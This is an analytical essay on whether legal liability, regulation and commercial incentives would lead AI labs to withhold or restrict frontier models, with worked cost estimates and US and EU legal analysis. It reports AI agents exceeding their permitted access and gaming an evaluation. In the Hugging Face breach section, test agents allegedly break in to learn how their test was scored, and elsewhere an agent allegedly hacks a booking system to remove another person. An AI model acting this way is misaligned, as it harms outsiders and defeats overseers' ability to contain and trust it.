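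Delaying a model does not always lower a company's share price. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors may have welcomed the caution, but over the weekend they had also heard unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as referring to "costly delays" in launching models. Amodei (2026) also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

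These figures allow a rough estimate of what one model's release is worth. Tom's Hardware calculated that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for marketing, partners' fees and the computing needed to serve customers. At that rate, third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would leave about $11 billion. Suppose the newest model earned half of that, and older Anthropic models would have earned half of the newest model's share if it had not been on sale. Withholding the newest model would then cost Anthropic about $2.8 billion a quarter, or a little over $900 million a month.

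Both halves are guesses. If the model's advantage lasted six months, release would be worth about $5.6 billion instead of the $10 billion assumed in the earlier example. A chance of about 2.2% of a very large disaster, rather than 4%, would then be enough to justify withholding the model, even before counting what release gives away to rivals.

### What researchers expect labs to do

Few studies have asked people inside the labs how they expect this decision to go. In the interviews mentioned earlier, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

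The interviewers asked whether organisations would release AI systems or keep them internal if the systems could significantly speed up AI research. Field and colleagues then used Anthropic's Claude to classify each participant's position from the transcript. Of the 20 people with a clear position, ten expected internal use, four expected public release and six gave a conditional answer, such as that it would depend on the company. The paper's abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for the looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

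Field also grouped the reasons people gave in the transcripts. The counts below are the number of transcripts in which each argument appeared. One person could give several arguments, including some on both sides, so the counts are not votes.

| Argument | Favours | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Release would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Computing power is limited | Internal use | 10 |
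| Release would spread dangerous or valuable capabilities | Internal use | 6 |
| Labs need revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Governments would intervene to stop labs keeping models internal | Public release | 7 |
| Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | Public release | 6 |
| Outside users would find valuable uses that the lab would miss | Public release | 4 |
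| Labs could not keep the capabilities secret for long | Public release | 3 |

One startup founder made roughly the same financial argument as Ball. He or she thought that people overrate the chance of secrecy, since labs have to raise about $20 billion a year and must show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a leading lab made a different argument, about how much revenue outside users could bring in. The researcher pointed out that labs know far less about every other field than they do about AI, so they could gain more by selling their models to experts in those fields than by trying to do all the work themselves.

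None of the listed arguments is about lawsuits or damages. The interviewers did not ask about liability, so participants may still have thought it important. But when participants could give any reason for keeping a model internal, they mostly gave commercial ones.

The study is weak evidence of what labs will do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part. Ten of the participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. One person developed the categories, and no one checked whether someone else would have sorted the answers the same way. The interviews took place before Anthropic restricted Mythos and before the company's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year.

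### Gains that have nothing to do with lawsuits

An AI model that speeds up research is worth more to a lab if its rivals don't have it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that companies have little reason to sell competitors a tool that would help them catch up, and that this will matter more as AI models get better at technical work. Its example is an internal coding assistant that Google trained on its own private data. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making AI-driven AI research the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic could lose more by helping rivals do the same research than by giving up several months of sales.

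How much a lab gains from keeping a model to itself depends on what rivals already have. A competitor with an equally good research model loses nothing when the lab withholds its own. Independent discovery, spying and leaks through departing staff also came up in three of the interview transcripts, and any of these would shorten the advantage.

Withholding also makes it harder for rivals to distil the model. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic complained of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by three Chinese labs. American labs want to use intellectual-property law against the practice, but restricting access protects them more reliably. Withholding the strongest model might also let a lab charge high prices for a weaker one for longer, if rivals would otherwise have used the stronger model to improve their own products.

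Computing power is a more immediate constraint. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes a "compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than the company can supply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing for paying customers and, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. Withholding a large model frees computing power for research or for serving smaller models to more people.

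A lab that keeps a model inside can give up considerable revenue. Anthropic took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers, before partners' fees and other costs. One former lab researcher in the interviews suggested, as an illustration, that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, or $10 for each dollar. If that ratio were right, research would be the better use of the capacity, though Anthropic's figure is an average and may differ from what it could earn on the next dollar it spent.

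A shortage of computing power does not always favour keeping the largest model internal, either. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* notes that Anthropic priced Mythos at five times its best public model at the time, and infers that Mythos needs much more computing power. If customers will pay five times as much for a model that uses five times the capacity, selling it earns the lab as much per chip as selling the smaller one. Withholding the larger model makes better use of scarce chips only if too few customers will pay the higher price. The shortage may also ease from 2027, as more of the capacity Anthropic has ordered comes online. Anthropic would then have less reason to ration its models and larger bills to pay.

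The same article describes an advantage the lab gains over companies that build products on top of AI models. Cursor, a coding tool, lets its users switch between models from different labs, but it cannot offer a model it cannot access. Customers who want the strongest model may have to use the lab's own product, which makes it harder for a rival to win them over.

All of these gains reduce the amount of liability needed to make a lab withhold a model. If they were worth $8 billion in the earlier example, then before counting liability, release would be only $2 billion better than withholding. A 0.8% chance of a very large disaster would then be enough for the lab to withhold the model, compared with 4% before. Liability would have changed the decision, but most of the reason for withholding would be the commercial gains.

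### Recovering part of the lost income

Restricted release brings in some revenue while keeping most of these advantages. A few hundred approved customers use less computing power than the general public, and the lab can watch them more closely for signs of distillation. Exclusivity can also attract business. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* reports that the board of an Asian bank called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could join Anthropic's Mythos programme, after the initial list included only one bank.

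By June 2026 Anthropic was extending that programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to eido-askayo. Even so, a group of that size would have to spend heavily to replace public sales. To bring in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at its spring 2026 pace, or $4.6 billion a year, 150 organisations would each have to pay about $31 million on average. Some large companies might pay that much, but The Indian Express reports that only about 1,900 of Anthropic's customers had spent even $1 million in the year to September. Ball made a similar point about the whole industry, writing that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve about a hundred approved companies.

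A lab can reach many more people by selling a weaker model derived from the one it withholds. It can distil the large model into a smaller one that costs less to run, or sell the same model with its most dangerous abilities limited. Anthropic said in April that it would reduce Mythos's hacking abilities before any public release. This version might be worth almost as much as the original to most customers, who have no use for those abilities. Distillation will probably lose the lab more sales, because the smaller model may also be worse at ordinary work, although its lower running costs can make up for some of the loss.

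How much of the original model's income a derived model can recover depends mostly on what rivals are selling. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's next model after GPT-6 had a much cooler reception and that its sales then stopped growing, so customers may not stay long with a lab whose public model falls behind. A derived model could bring in most of the original's income if it is still the best on the market, but far less if a rival has released something better. Each lab would therefore lose less in sales if liability led every lab to withhold its best model than if liability fell on that lab alone.

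## Legal exposure for released models and for internal use

Withholding a model would do little to reduce a lab's liability if outsiders could sue just as successfully over the lab's own use of it. The argument that liability would lead labs to withhold models therefore depends on a legal difference between release and internal use. American law contains one, but it is narrower than the argument implies, and some harms are easier to blame on a lab when no customer was involved.

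### Claims over released models

A person who sues a lab for negligence must show that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused their injury. Launching a model too soon might count as such a failure. Ramakrishnan cites the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after an OpenAI chatbot allegedly encouraged him. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

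If a short testing period can count as evidence of negligence, a lab has a direct reason to take longer over each launch. It has less reason to cancel the launch, because thorough testing would give it a good defence. So far, the legal pressure falls mainly on ordinary releases. The lawsuits that Ramakrishnan lists concern consumer chatbots, not the models that labs consider too dangerous for the public. Axios counts a dozen cases against OpenAI alone, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm.

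Some of these plaintiffs also claim that the chatbot was a defective product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed such a claim to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, treating the company's chatbot as a product. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so the case did not reach a verdict.

Even where the claim is available, liability may not be strict. Under the common risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. California jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible and at what cost. If the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the maker must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Ramakrishnan considers this test close to negligence in practice. It also fits some AI accidents badly. If a lab's staff fail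 to notice that a customer is planning a cyberattack, the fault lies in their monitoring, and the model's design may not be defective.

Other courts ask whether the product was less safe than consumers would expect. This test can leave people who did not buy or use the product without a claim. For example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser maker by someone injured after a third party turned its fertiliser into a weapon. The victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. People hurt by a cyberattack from an AI lab's customer could face the same difficulty, since the model may have done exactly what the customer wanted.

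A lab can also be liable for failing to warn users about a danger. It is hard to prove that someone would have acted differently after a proper warning, so courts often presume that they would have. But adding a warning costs a lab less than withholding a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court described a drug maker's duty of care as a range. A warning might be enough for a minor risk, while a drug too harmful for anyone to use should not be sold. If courts treated AI models the same way, liability for failure to warn would seldom require a lab to withhold one.

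People's greatest fear about capable models is that customers will use them to commit crimes. American courts have often been reluctant to blame sellers for what their customers do. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that a buyer has a valid driving licence. Some people in the industry want AI labs to be exempt from all liability for misuse. Ramakrishnan thinks that would be indefensible, but he accepts that courts may need to limit this liability. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned to hack into a digital wallet and steal from it, he expects virtually all courts would refuse to hold the lab liable merely because its model taught the skill. A lab that had ignored clear signs of an attack would be more likely to be held liable. A safe harbour for customers' misuse, like the one described earlier, would further reduce labs' exposure.

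Victims also have to show that the attacker used a particular lab's model. The lab's records may prove this if the model runs on its computers, but there may be no record if the attacker downloaded the weights. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a lab a financial reason to choose open-source release, although it is the riskier option. Fear of lawsuits could therefore lead a lab to release a model's weights instead of withholding the model, though under negligence a jury might find that choice careless.

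American negligence law generally does not require people to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from an injury or damage to property. If a lab carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds someone of their savings, the victim may therefore have no negligence claim against the lab. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps a "remedial black-hole problem" and wants courts to close them. Until they do, a lab's expected liability can be far smaller than the harm its model causes.

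Even when someone has a good claim, several parties may share the blame. Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. That person might blame the man, the company that built the agent or the lab that made the underlying model. If a lab's own staff had given the instruction to an internal agent, far fewer parties could share the blame.

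### Claims over internal use

Negligence law requires a lab to take reasonable care towards outsiders when it uses a model for its own work. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a lab uses an unreleased model to advertise its other chatbots on message boards. The model confirms a reader's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the reader attacks the brother. The brother could sue for negligence, though not under product liability.

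A lab that keeps a model private also has to protect it from theft. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognised that someone holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. By the same reasoning, a lab that failed to secure a dangerous model might have to compensate the thief's victims. Restricted release creates a similar duty. If a lab gives a model to an outside tester without reasonable checks, and a criminal working there misuses it, the victims could argue that the lab was negligent.

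Strict liability might even apply more readily to internal use than to release. American courts impose it on a small number of activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. They have generally refused to extend it to companies that sell dangerous things, reasoning in gun cases that the danger comes from how buyers use the weapon. A lab could use that argument to defend general release, but it would be less helpful if the lab's own staff were running the dangerous model, much as a blasting company sets off its own explosives. If courts took up Porcaro's comparison between advanced AI and dynamite, a lab that withheld its model but used it internally might still be using it in the way most exposed to strict liability. American courts may never accept that comparison.

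### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest example of an unreleased model harming an outsider is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills. In its August 2026 investigation, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

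In some respects, this would be a simpler negligence case than one over a released model. OpenAI was running the test itself, so it could not blame a malicious customer or a business that had modified the model. A California law passed in 2025 also prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The main dispute would be whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions to contain the agents. Negligence covers foreseeable risks, so a lab that had a similar escape now would find it harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

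It is less clear what Hugging Face could recover. If its losses were mainly the cost of investigating the attack and improving its security, a court might treat them as purely financial. Its claim would be stronger if the agents had destroyed data or damaged equipment, although courts might disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

Trespass to property, an older claim, might not help either. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass because they did not damage Intel's computers or impair how they worked. A break-in is more serious than unwanted email, but Hugging Face might still have to show that its computers were damaged or impaired.

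The main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue for their losses, but it is aimed at people who access computers knowingly or intentionally. A lab that merely failed to contain its agents could argue that it never intended them to break in. Ramakrishnan considers a similar problem with released models that hack other people's computers. He concludes that courts would have to create a new duty of care, borrowing from the Act, before victims could recover from a negligent developer.

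Public officials don't have to prove losses in the same way before they act. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, which could lead to scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. Under consumer-protection law, for example, they might ask whether OpenAI had misled customers about its security. Senator Hawley also opened an inquiry, according to Axios's September 2026 article *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Neither the document requests nor the Senate inquiry is a claim for damages, so they give little idea of what a court would make OpenAI pay.

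### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is stricter than American negligence law but covers fewer victims. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, including software, whether customers download it or use it online. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided the claimant has shown that it is likely.

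A company places a product on the market when it first supplies the product for distribution, consumption or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Releasing even a free chatbot to the public through a website therefore qualifies, and restricted release to paying partners in Europe probably does too. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity.

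The directive can also cover a product that is never released. Putting a product into service means using it in the EU for the first time, as part of a commercial activity, before anyone has placed it on the market. A manufacturer can be a company that develops a product for its own use. Together, these definitions suggest that a lab could be strictly liable for harm done by a model it uses only internally.

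However, the first use has to take place in the EU. An American lab that used an unreleased model only in California would probably fall outside the directive, even if the model injured someone in France. A lab whose staff in Dublin used the model in their everyday work might fall within it. It is also unclear whether a safety test counts as use in a commercial activity. So a lab could avoid some liability under the directive by keeping a model out of the EU altogether, while still releasing it elsewhere.

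The directive's largest gap concerns who can claim. Only individuals can, and only for these kinds of harm:

- death or physical injury, and psychological harm that doctors recognise
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses it for professional purposes

Purely financial losses and invasions of privacy are not enough by themselves to support a claim under the directive. Hugging Face therefore could not have claimed for the July breach, even if OpenAI had tested the agents in Dublin after the new rules took effect. Patients injured in a cyberattack on a hospital might be able to claim, but the hospital could not. The directive does more for people harmed directly by a chatbot than for the companies that would bear much of the cost of a large cyberattack, so it gives labs more reason to be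 careful with consumer products than to withhold a model because of its hacking abilities.

A lab can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. It isn't enough that the lab didn't know about the defect, so a lab that skipped testing would still be liable for a defect that testing could have revealed. This gives labs a reason to delay release while they look for defects.

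The start date of Europe's new product liability rules may have given labs a small reason to release finished models there sooner. A 1985 directive still governs products that reached the market before that date, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered standalone software. However, a substantial update could later bring a model under the new rules.

The table compares the kinds of law that might apply. The American columns follow Ramakrishnan's analysis. "Yes" means the law can apply, not that a victim would win.

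| What the lab does | US negligence | US product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access online | Yes | Yes, if the model is a product | Yes |
| Posts the weights for commercial advantage | Yes | Arguable | Probably |
| Posts the weights with no commercial motive | Yes | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| Gives a safety tester free access | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Uses the model only internally | Yes | No | Possibly, if first used in the EU |

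### Regulation and the difficulty of seeing internal use

Unlike liability, regulation can require a lab to publish a safety plan or report its risks in advance, and regulators can fine the lab for not doing so even if nobody is hurt. A lab might therefore withhold a model to avoid regulatory duties that begin at release, and outsiders could mistake this for fear of lawsuits.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how far such duties extend to models that stay inside the company. They found that the main laws do not treat internal use alike:

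- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover it and require quarterly summaries. But the laws apply some duties only to models a lab uses "extensively" inside the company, and do not define that word.
- The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems that the company develops and uses solely for scientific research.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would allow enforcement only after external release.

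The idea that regulation begins at release therefore fits the federal bill better than the laws already in force. But internal use still attracts less scrutiny in practice. Kwon and Casper note that user reports, outside research and press coverage give regulators evidence about a released model. Regulators have none of these sources for a model that never leaves the company. Such a model may also change continuously because no customers need a stable version, so an assessment can soon be out of date.

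The same secrecy could protect a lab from lawsuits. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its August 2026 technical report. The victim of a less noticeable attack might never learn which lab's model was responsible. A low chance of discovery makes the expected liability for internal use low, even when the law would require the lab to pay.

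Reporting rules may reduce that advantage. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. SB 53 also protects some employees who report wrongdoing. But Kwon and Casper point out that the risk summaries are confidential and omit the underlying test data, and that neither law provides for independent verification. Victims may therefore still find it hard to get the evidence they need.

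Internal models can also be more dangerous to use. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which labs train to comply with any request and use for research. Some internal systems can also change code, start training runs or give instructions to other AI systems. A lab that withholds such a model avoids the risks of millions of customers using it, but its employees may use it with fewer safeguards and wider access than any customer would have.

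### Care and activity

The economist Steven Shavell showed in a 1980 paper, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, why strict liability can lead even careful people to do less of something risky. He distinguished between care, which is how safely someone does something risky, and activity, which is how much of it they do. A driver can take care by keeping to the speed limit and reduce activity by driving less.

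In a simple version of Shavell's model, someone does z units of an activity and gets a benefit of b(z). Each unit costs x in precautions and causes expected harm of l(x) to strangers, which falls as precautions increase. Suppose the law sets the right standard of care, x*. Under negligence, people who meet the standard pay for their precautions but not for the remaining harm, so they choose the amount of activity that maximises:

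b(z) − z·x*

Under strict liability they also pay for the remaining harm, so they maximise:

b(z) − z·(x + l(x))

They still have a reason to take the right amount of care, because precautions reduce the damages they expect to pay. But each unit of activity now costs them more, so they do less of it.

For an AI lab, activity could mean the number of people it serves. Suppose reasonable safeguards cost $2 million for every million users and leave $5 million in expected harm. The table shows the extra profit from each additional million users before those costs, using figures invented for illustration.

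| Users | Extra profit before these costs | Net gain under negligence | Net gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million | $20 million | $18 million | $13 million |
| Second million | $12 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Third million | $6 million | $4 million | −$1 million |
| Fourth million | $3 million | $1 million | −$4 million |

A careful lab would serve all four million people under negligence but only two million under strict liability. It would withhold the model from everyone only if the remaining harm exceeded $18 million per million users. Strict liability can therefore make a release smaller without preventing it entirely.

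Courts make mistakes, so even a careful lab could lose a negligence case, but care should greatly reduce that risk. If good safeguards cut the lab's average share of the harm from 50% to 5% in the earlier example of a very large disaster, the threshold for withholding the model would rise from a 4% chance of disaster to 40%. A negligence rule would then give the lab a strong reason to build the safeguards and little reason to withhold the model once they were in place.

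The exception is a model so dangerous that releasing it is careless in itself. Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law can deal with such a model. He argues that courts look for a particular precaution the defendant should have taken. If a model fails in a way that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, there is no such precaution, and courts don't examine the decision to release it.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can treat releasing a model despite a serious known risk as a lack of care, just as it can find a company negligent for selling a drug that nobody should take. He cites a 1951 British case in which Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. Courts tolerate some unnecessary risk from ordinary activities, such as driving a longer route because it is more attractive. Ramakrishnan thinks they would be much less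 tolerant of a lab that released a dangerous model and argued that it could not have made it safer. He expects that defence to invite punitive damages. In the cases he found over dangerous behaviour by AI models, developers had instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

If he is right, negligence law can lead a lab to withhold a model only in the narrow range of cases where the lab knows of a serious danger it cannot adequately reduce and the benefits of release are too small to justify the risk. A lab's most capable model could well meet these conditions, but a weaker model whose problems the lab already knows how to handle probably would not.

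### The dispute over strict liability

Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, which undermines much of the case for withholding models. Weil and Porcaro want courts to impose it anyway, at least for the most dangerous systems.

Weil's argument rests partly on the difficulty of proving negligence. If a lab skips a safety test and its model later injures someone, the victim has to show under negligence law that the test would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the lab would have found the problem and delayed the launch. That may be impossible to prove, since nobody fully understands how these models work. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show that the model caused the injury.

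Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed such requirements when they would defeat a whole class of reasonable claims, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a jury can infer the cause if the defendant's negligence made a certain type of accident more likely and such an accident then happened. Ramakrishnan also proposes that a jury should be able to infer negligence from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car goes through a red light, a court may be able to infer fault without examining the car's data. These changes would increase the labs' expected liability without making them pay for every accident.

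The two sides also disagree about the benefits of AI. A lab receives only part of the value of a useful model, but under strict liability it would pay for all the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most users benefit, but a few might use the information to hurt themselves. If the lab had to pay in every such case, it might make the chatbot refuse far too often. It might also prefer to sell to businesses, since members of the public are more likely to bring claims over mental health. In both cases the lab would restrict what it offers without withholding the model.

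Shavell and Weil's answer to this is for governments to subsidise activities that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work for AI. A general subsidy would make the lab richer, but the lab would still save money by blocking any answer that could lead to a claim. To change that, the government would have to subsidise particular abilities in particular circumstances, and he thinks it is unlikely to have the expertise.

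Existing law presents other obstacles to treating the development of these models as abnormally dangerous. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity cannot be abnormally dangerous if it is in common use. As more companies develop models with advanced hacking abilities, it will become harder to argue that building one is unusual. Courts would also have to decide which abilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid on its own might be an easy case, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software is harder to classify because it is useful to both attackers and defenders.

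For very large disasters, strict liability could weaken the incentive to choose a safer release. Ramakrishnan imagines a lab with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with the safer method and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the lab, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer method. Under negligence, choosing the safer method might persuade a jury that the lab had been careful. However, it is far from certain that juries would recognise the difference after a catastrophe, and the argument depends on their doing so.

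Legislatures could impose strict liability even if courts refused. The effect on releases would depend on which models the law covered. If it covered only models with exceptionally dangerous abilities, a lab would have more reason to withhold its strongest model or to remove those abilities before release. Its weaker models would remain under negligence, where careful testing helps protect the lab, so it might release them about as quickly as before.

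## How much of the damage a lab would pay

As Friedman points out, a judgment-proof lab, one that cannot pay all the damages it owes, has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond what it could pay.

### Why liability deters least for the largest disasters

Suppose a lab can pay at most $500 billion, its model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a court is certain to hold it liable. If the disaster would do $400 billion of damage, a safeguard that halved the damage would save the lab $2 billion on average, so the lab would pay up to $2 billion for it. If the disaster would do $4 trillion of damage, the same safeguard would spare the public $20 billion on average. But it would save the lab nothing, because a disaster would cost the lab $500 billion with or without the safeguard.

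Cutting the chance of the $4 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5% would still save the lab an expected $2.5 billion, compared with $20 billion for the public. Withholding the model also lowers the chance, so liability gives the lab some reason to withhold it, but a much weaker reason than the danger would justify. Liability gives the lab no reason to delay a launch for work that would only limit the disaster's damage, such as helping hospitals prepare to run without their computers.

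### What a trillion-dollar valuation changes

A start-up worth $5 billion can lose only $5 billion, whether its model does $10 billion of damage or $10 trillion. The largest labs have far more to lose. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the sale valued the company at around $1.5 trillion and the shares closed 17% higher, which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion.

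Victims could collect much less than that. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money before the listing at $131 billion, above the $122 billion in cash and short-term investments mentioned earlier. The company then raised about $105 billion from new shares, so it may have had roughly $230 billion in total. But it has also committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, its suppliers could compete with the victims for its cash. The rest of its market value depends on future sales, which might never happen.

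However, a lab's decision to release a model depends more on what its owners could lose than on what victims could collect. The table uses the $16 trillion disaster and the earlier example, in which releasing the model is worth $10 billion more than withholding it and courts make the lab pay after half of all disasters.

| What the lab's owners could lose | As a share of the damage | Withholding pays if the chance is above |
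|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.3% | 40% |
| $230 billion | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| $500 billion | 3.1% | 4% |
| $1.75 trillion | 10.9% | 1.1% |

A richer lab is therefore easier to deter if the gain from release stays the same. If the gain grows in proportion to the company's value, size makes no difference. A lab that would earn 2% of its own value from a release faces the same 4% threshold whether it is worth $50 billion or $1 trillion. A start-up that could earn half of its value from one launch would go ahead however likely a disaster was.

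Anthropic looks easier to deter than most start-ups. On the earlier rough estimate, one release might be worth $5.6 billion to it, about 0.3% of its value after its first day of trading, so the threshold would be only about 0.6%. But its share price also depends on investors expecting it to keep selling better models. If it regularly withheld its best models, it could lose part of its value even if no disaster happened.

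Anthropic's leaders have a lot of their own money at risk. The Korea Times reports that Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. They sold a little over 1% of that stake in the listing. But now that the shares trade publicly, any investor who is free to sell can do so before a lawsuit succeeds, and will lose nothing from the damages unless buyers already expect them.

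### Other reasons harm goes unpaid

A lab that has enough money may still not pay. Victims may be unable to show which lab's model an attacker used, or that better testing would have prevented the attack. Others may not know that an AI model was involved. If criminals used a model to steal $200 from each of five million people, the total loss would be $1 billion, but few victims would investigate a $200 loss. American courts allow people to combine small claims in a class action, but someone first has to trace the thefts to the lab.

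A lab can also use its contracts to limit what customers may claim from it, or to make a business customer reimburse it for lawsuits. Such terms do not normally bind people who never signed them, so they are more useful against claims from dissatisfied users than against claims from the victims of a cyberattack.

Delays in court also reduce what damages cost a lab. If a lab could earn 10% a year on its money, a $100 billion bill due in ten years would cost it about $39 billion today. In the earlier example, a ten-year wait would raise the threshold for withholding from a 4% chance of disaster to a little over 10%, unless the courts added interest.

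According to Dean Ball's 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, victims receive only about half of the compensation in American injury cases, and the rest goes to lawyers and administrative costs. This makes lawsuits a poor way to compensate people, but it does not weaken deterrence, because the lab pays the same amount either way.

Some of these errors could make a lab pay too much. Ball notes that lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Anthropic and Alibaba. He expects that if Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. A rich lab might therefore avoid supplying models to careless start-ups, while still selling them to established companies.

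Some plaintiffs are suing before a disaster happens. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy organisations alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A court order to stop would work even against a lab that could not pay damages. But negligence law normally requires an injury, so suing before one occurs may not get far.

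### Whether labs would avoid disasters anyway

In online forum discussions of AI policy, some people doubt that liability would change labs' behaviour much. One argument is that a disaster costing even $1 billion would already do terrible damage to the business and reputation of a company such as Microsoft, so the prospect of a court judgment years later would barely affect its decisions. Sceptics also point out that American companies could be sued for pollution long before the Environmental Protection Agency existed, and that this did not work well.

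The argument is strongest for well-publicised disasters. Suppose an accident that did $100 billion of damage would also reduce a lab's value by $300 billion, as customers left and governments intervened. If courts made the lab pay for all the damage in half of such accidents, liability would add an average of $50 billion to its loss. If releasing the model were worth $10 billion to the lab, liability would lower the chance of an accident at which the lab would withhold it only from 3.3% to 2.9%. If the accident would destroy the company anyway, liability would add nothing to its loss.

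Liability matters more for harm that customers don't notice or don't care about, such as a steady stream of frauds against strangers. Ordinary models can cause this kind of harm, so the sceptics' argument counts more against the prediction that labs would withhold their best models than against the prediction that they would slow other releases.

One reply in the same discussions is that lawsuits let lawyers demand internal messages and test results, which might show that a lab ignored a warning. Without such evidence, the public might never learn who was responsible for a disaster, and the lab's reputation would suffer less. Liability could therefore strengthen the commercial penalty that sceptics rely on.

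### What insurance would change

The argument that liability would lead labs to withhold models assumes that each lab bears its liability alone. Common Dreams observes that this is not how the law usually treats dangerous businesses. The law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, on the premise that someone will compensate the victims. For a chemical plant, the money may come from insurance, bonds or a compensation fund.

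If an insurer could judge the risk of each AI model accurately, insurance would not make release cheaper. Before any disaster, the lab would pay a premium equal to its expected liability, plus something for the insurer's costs and profit.

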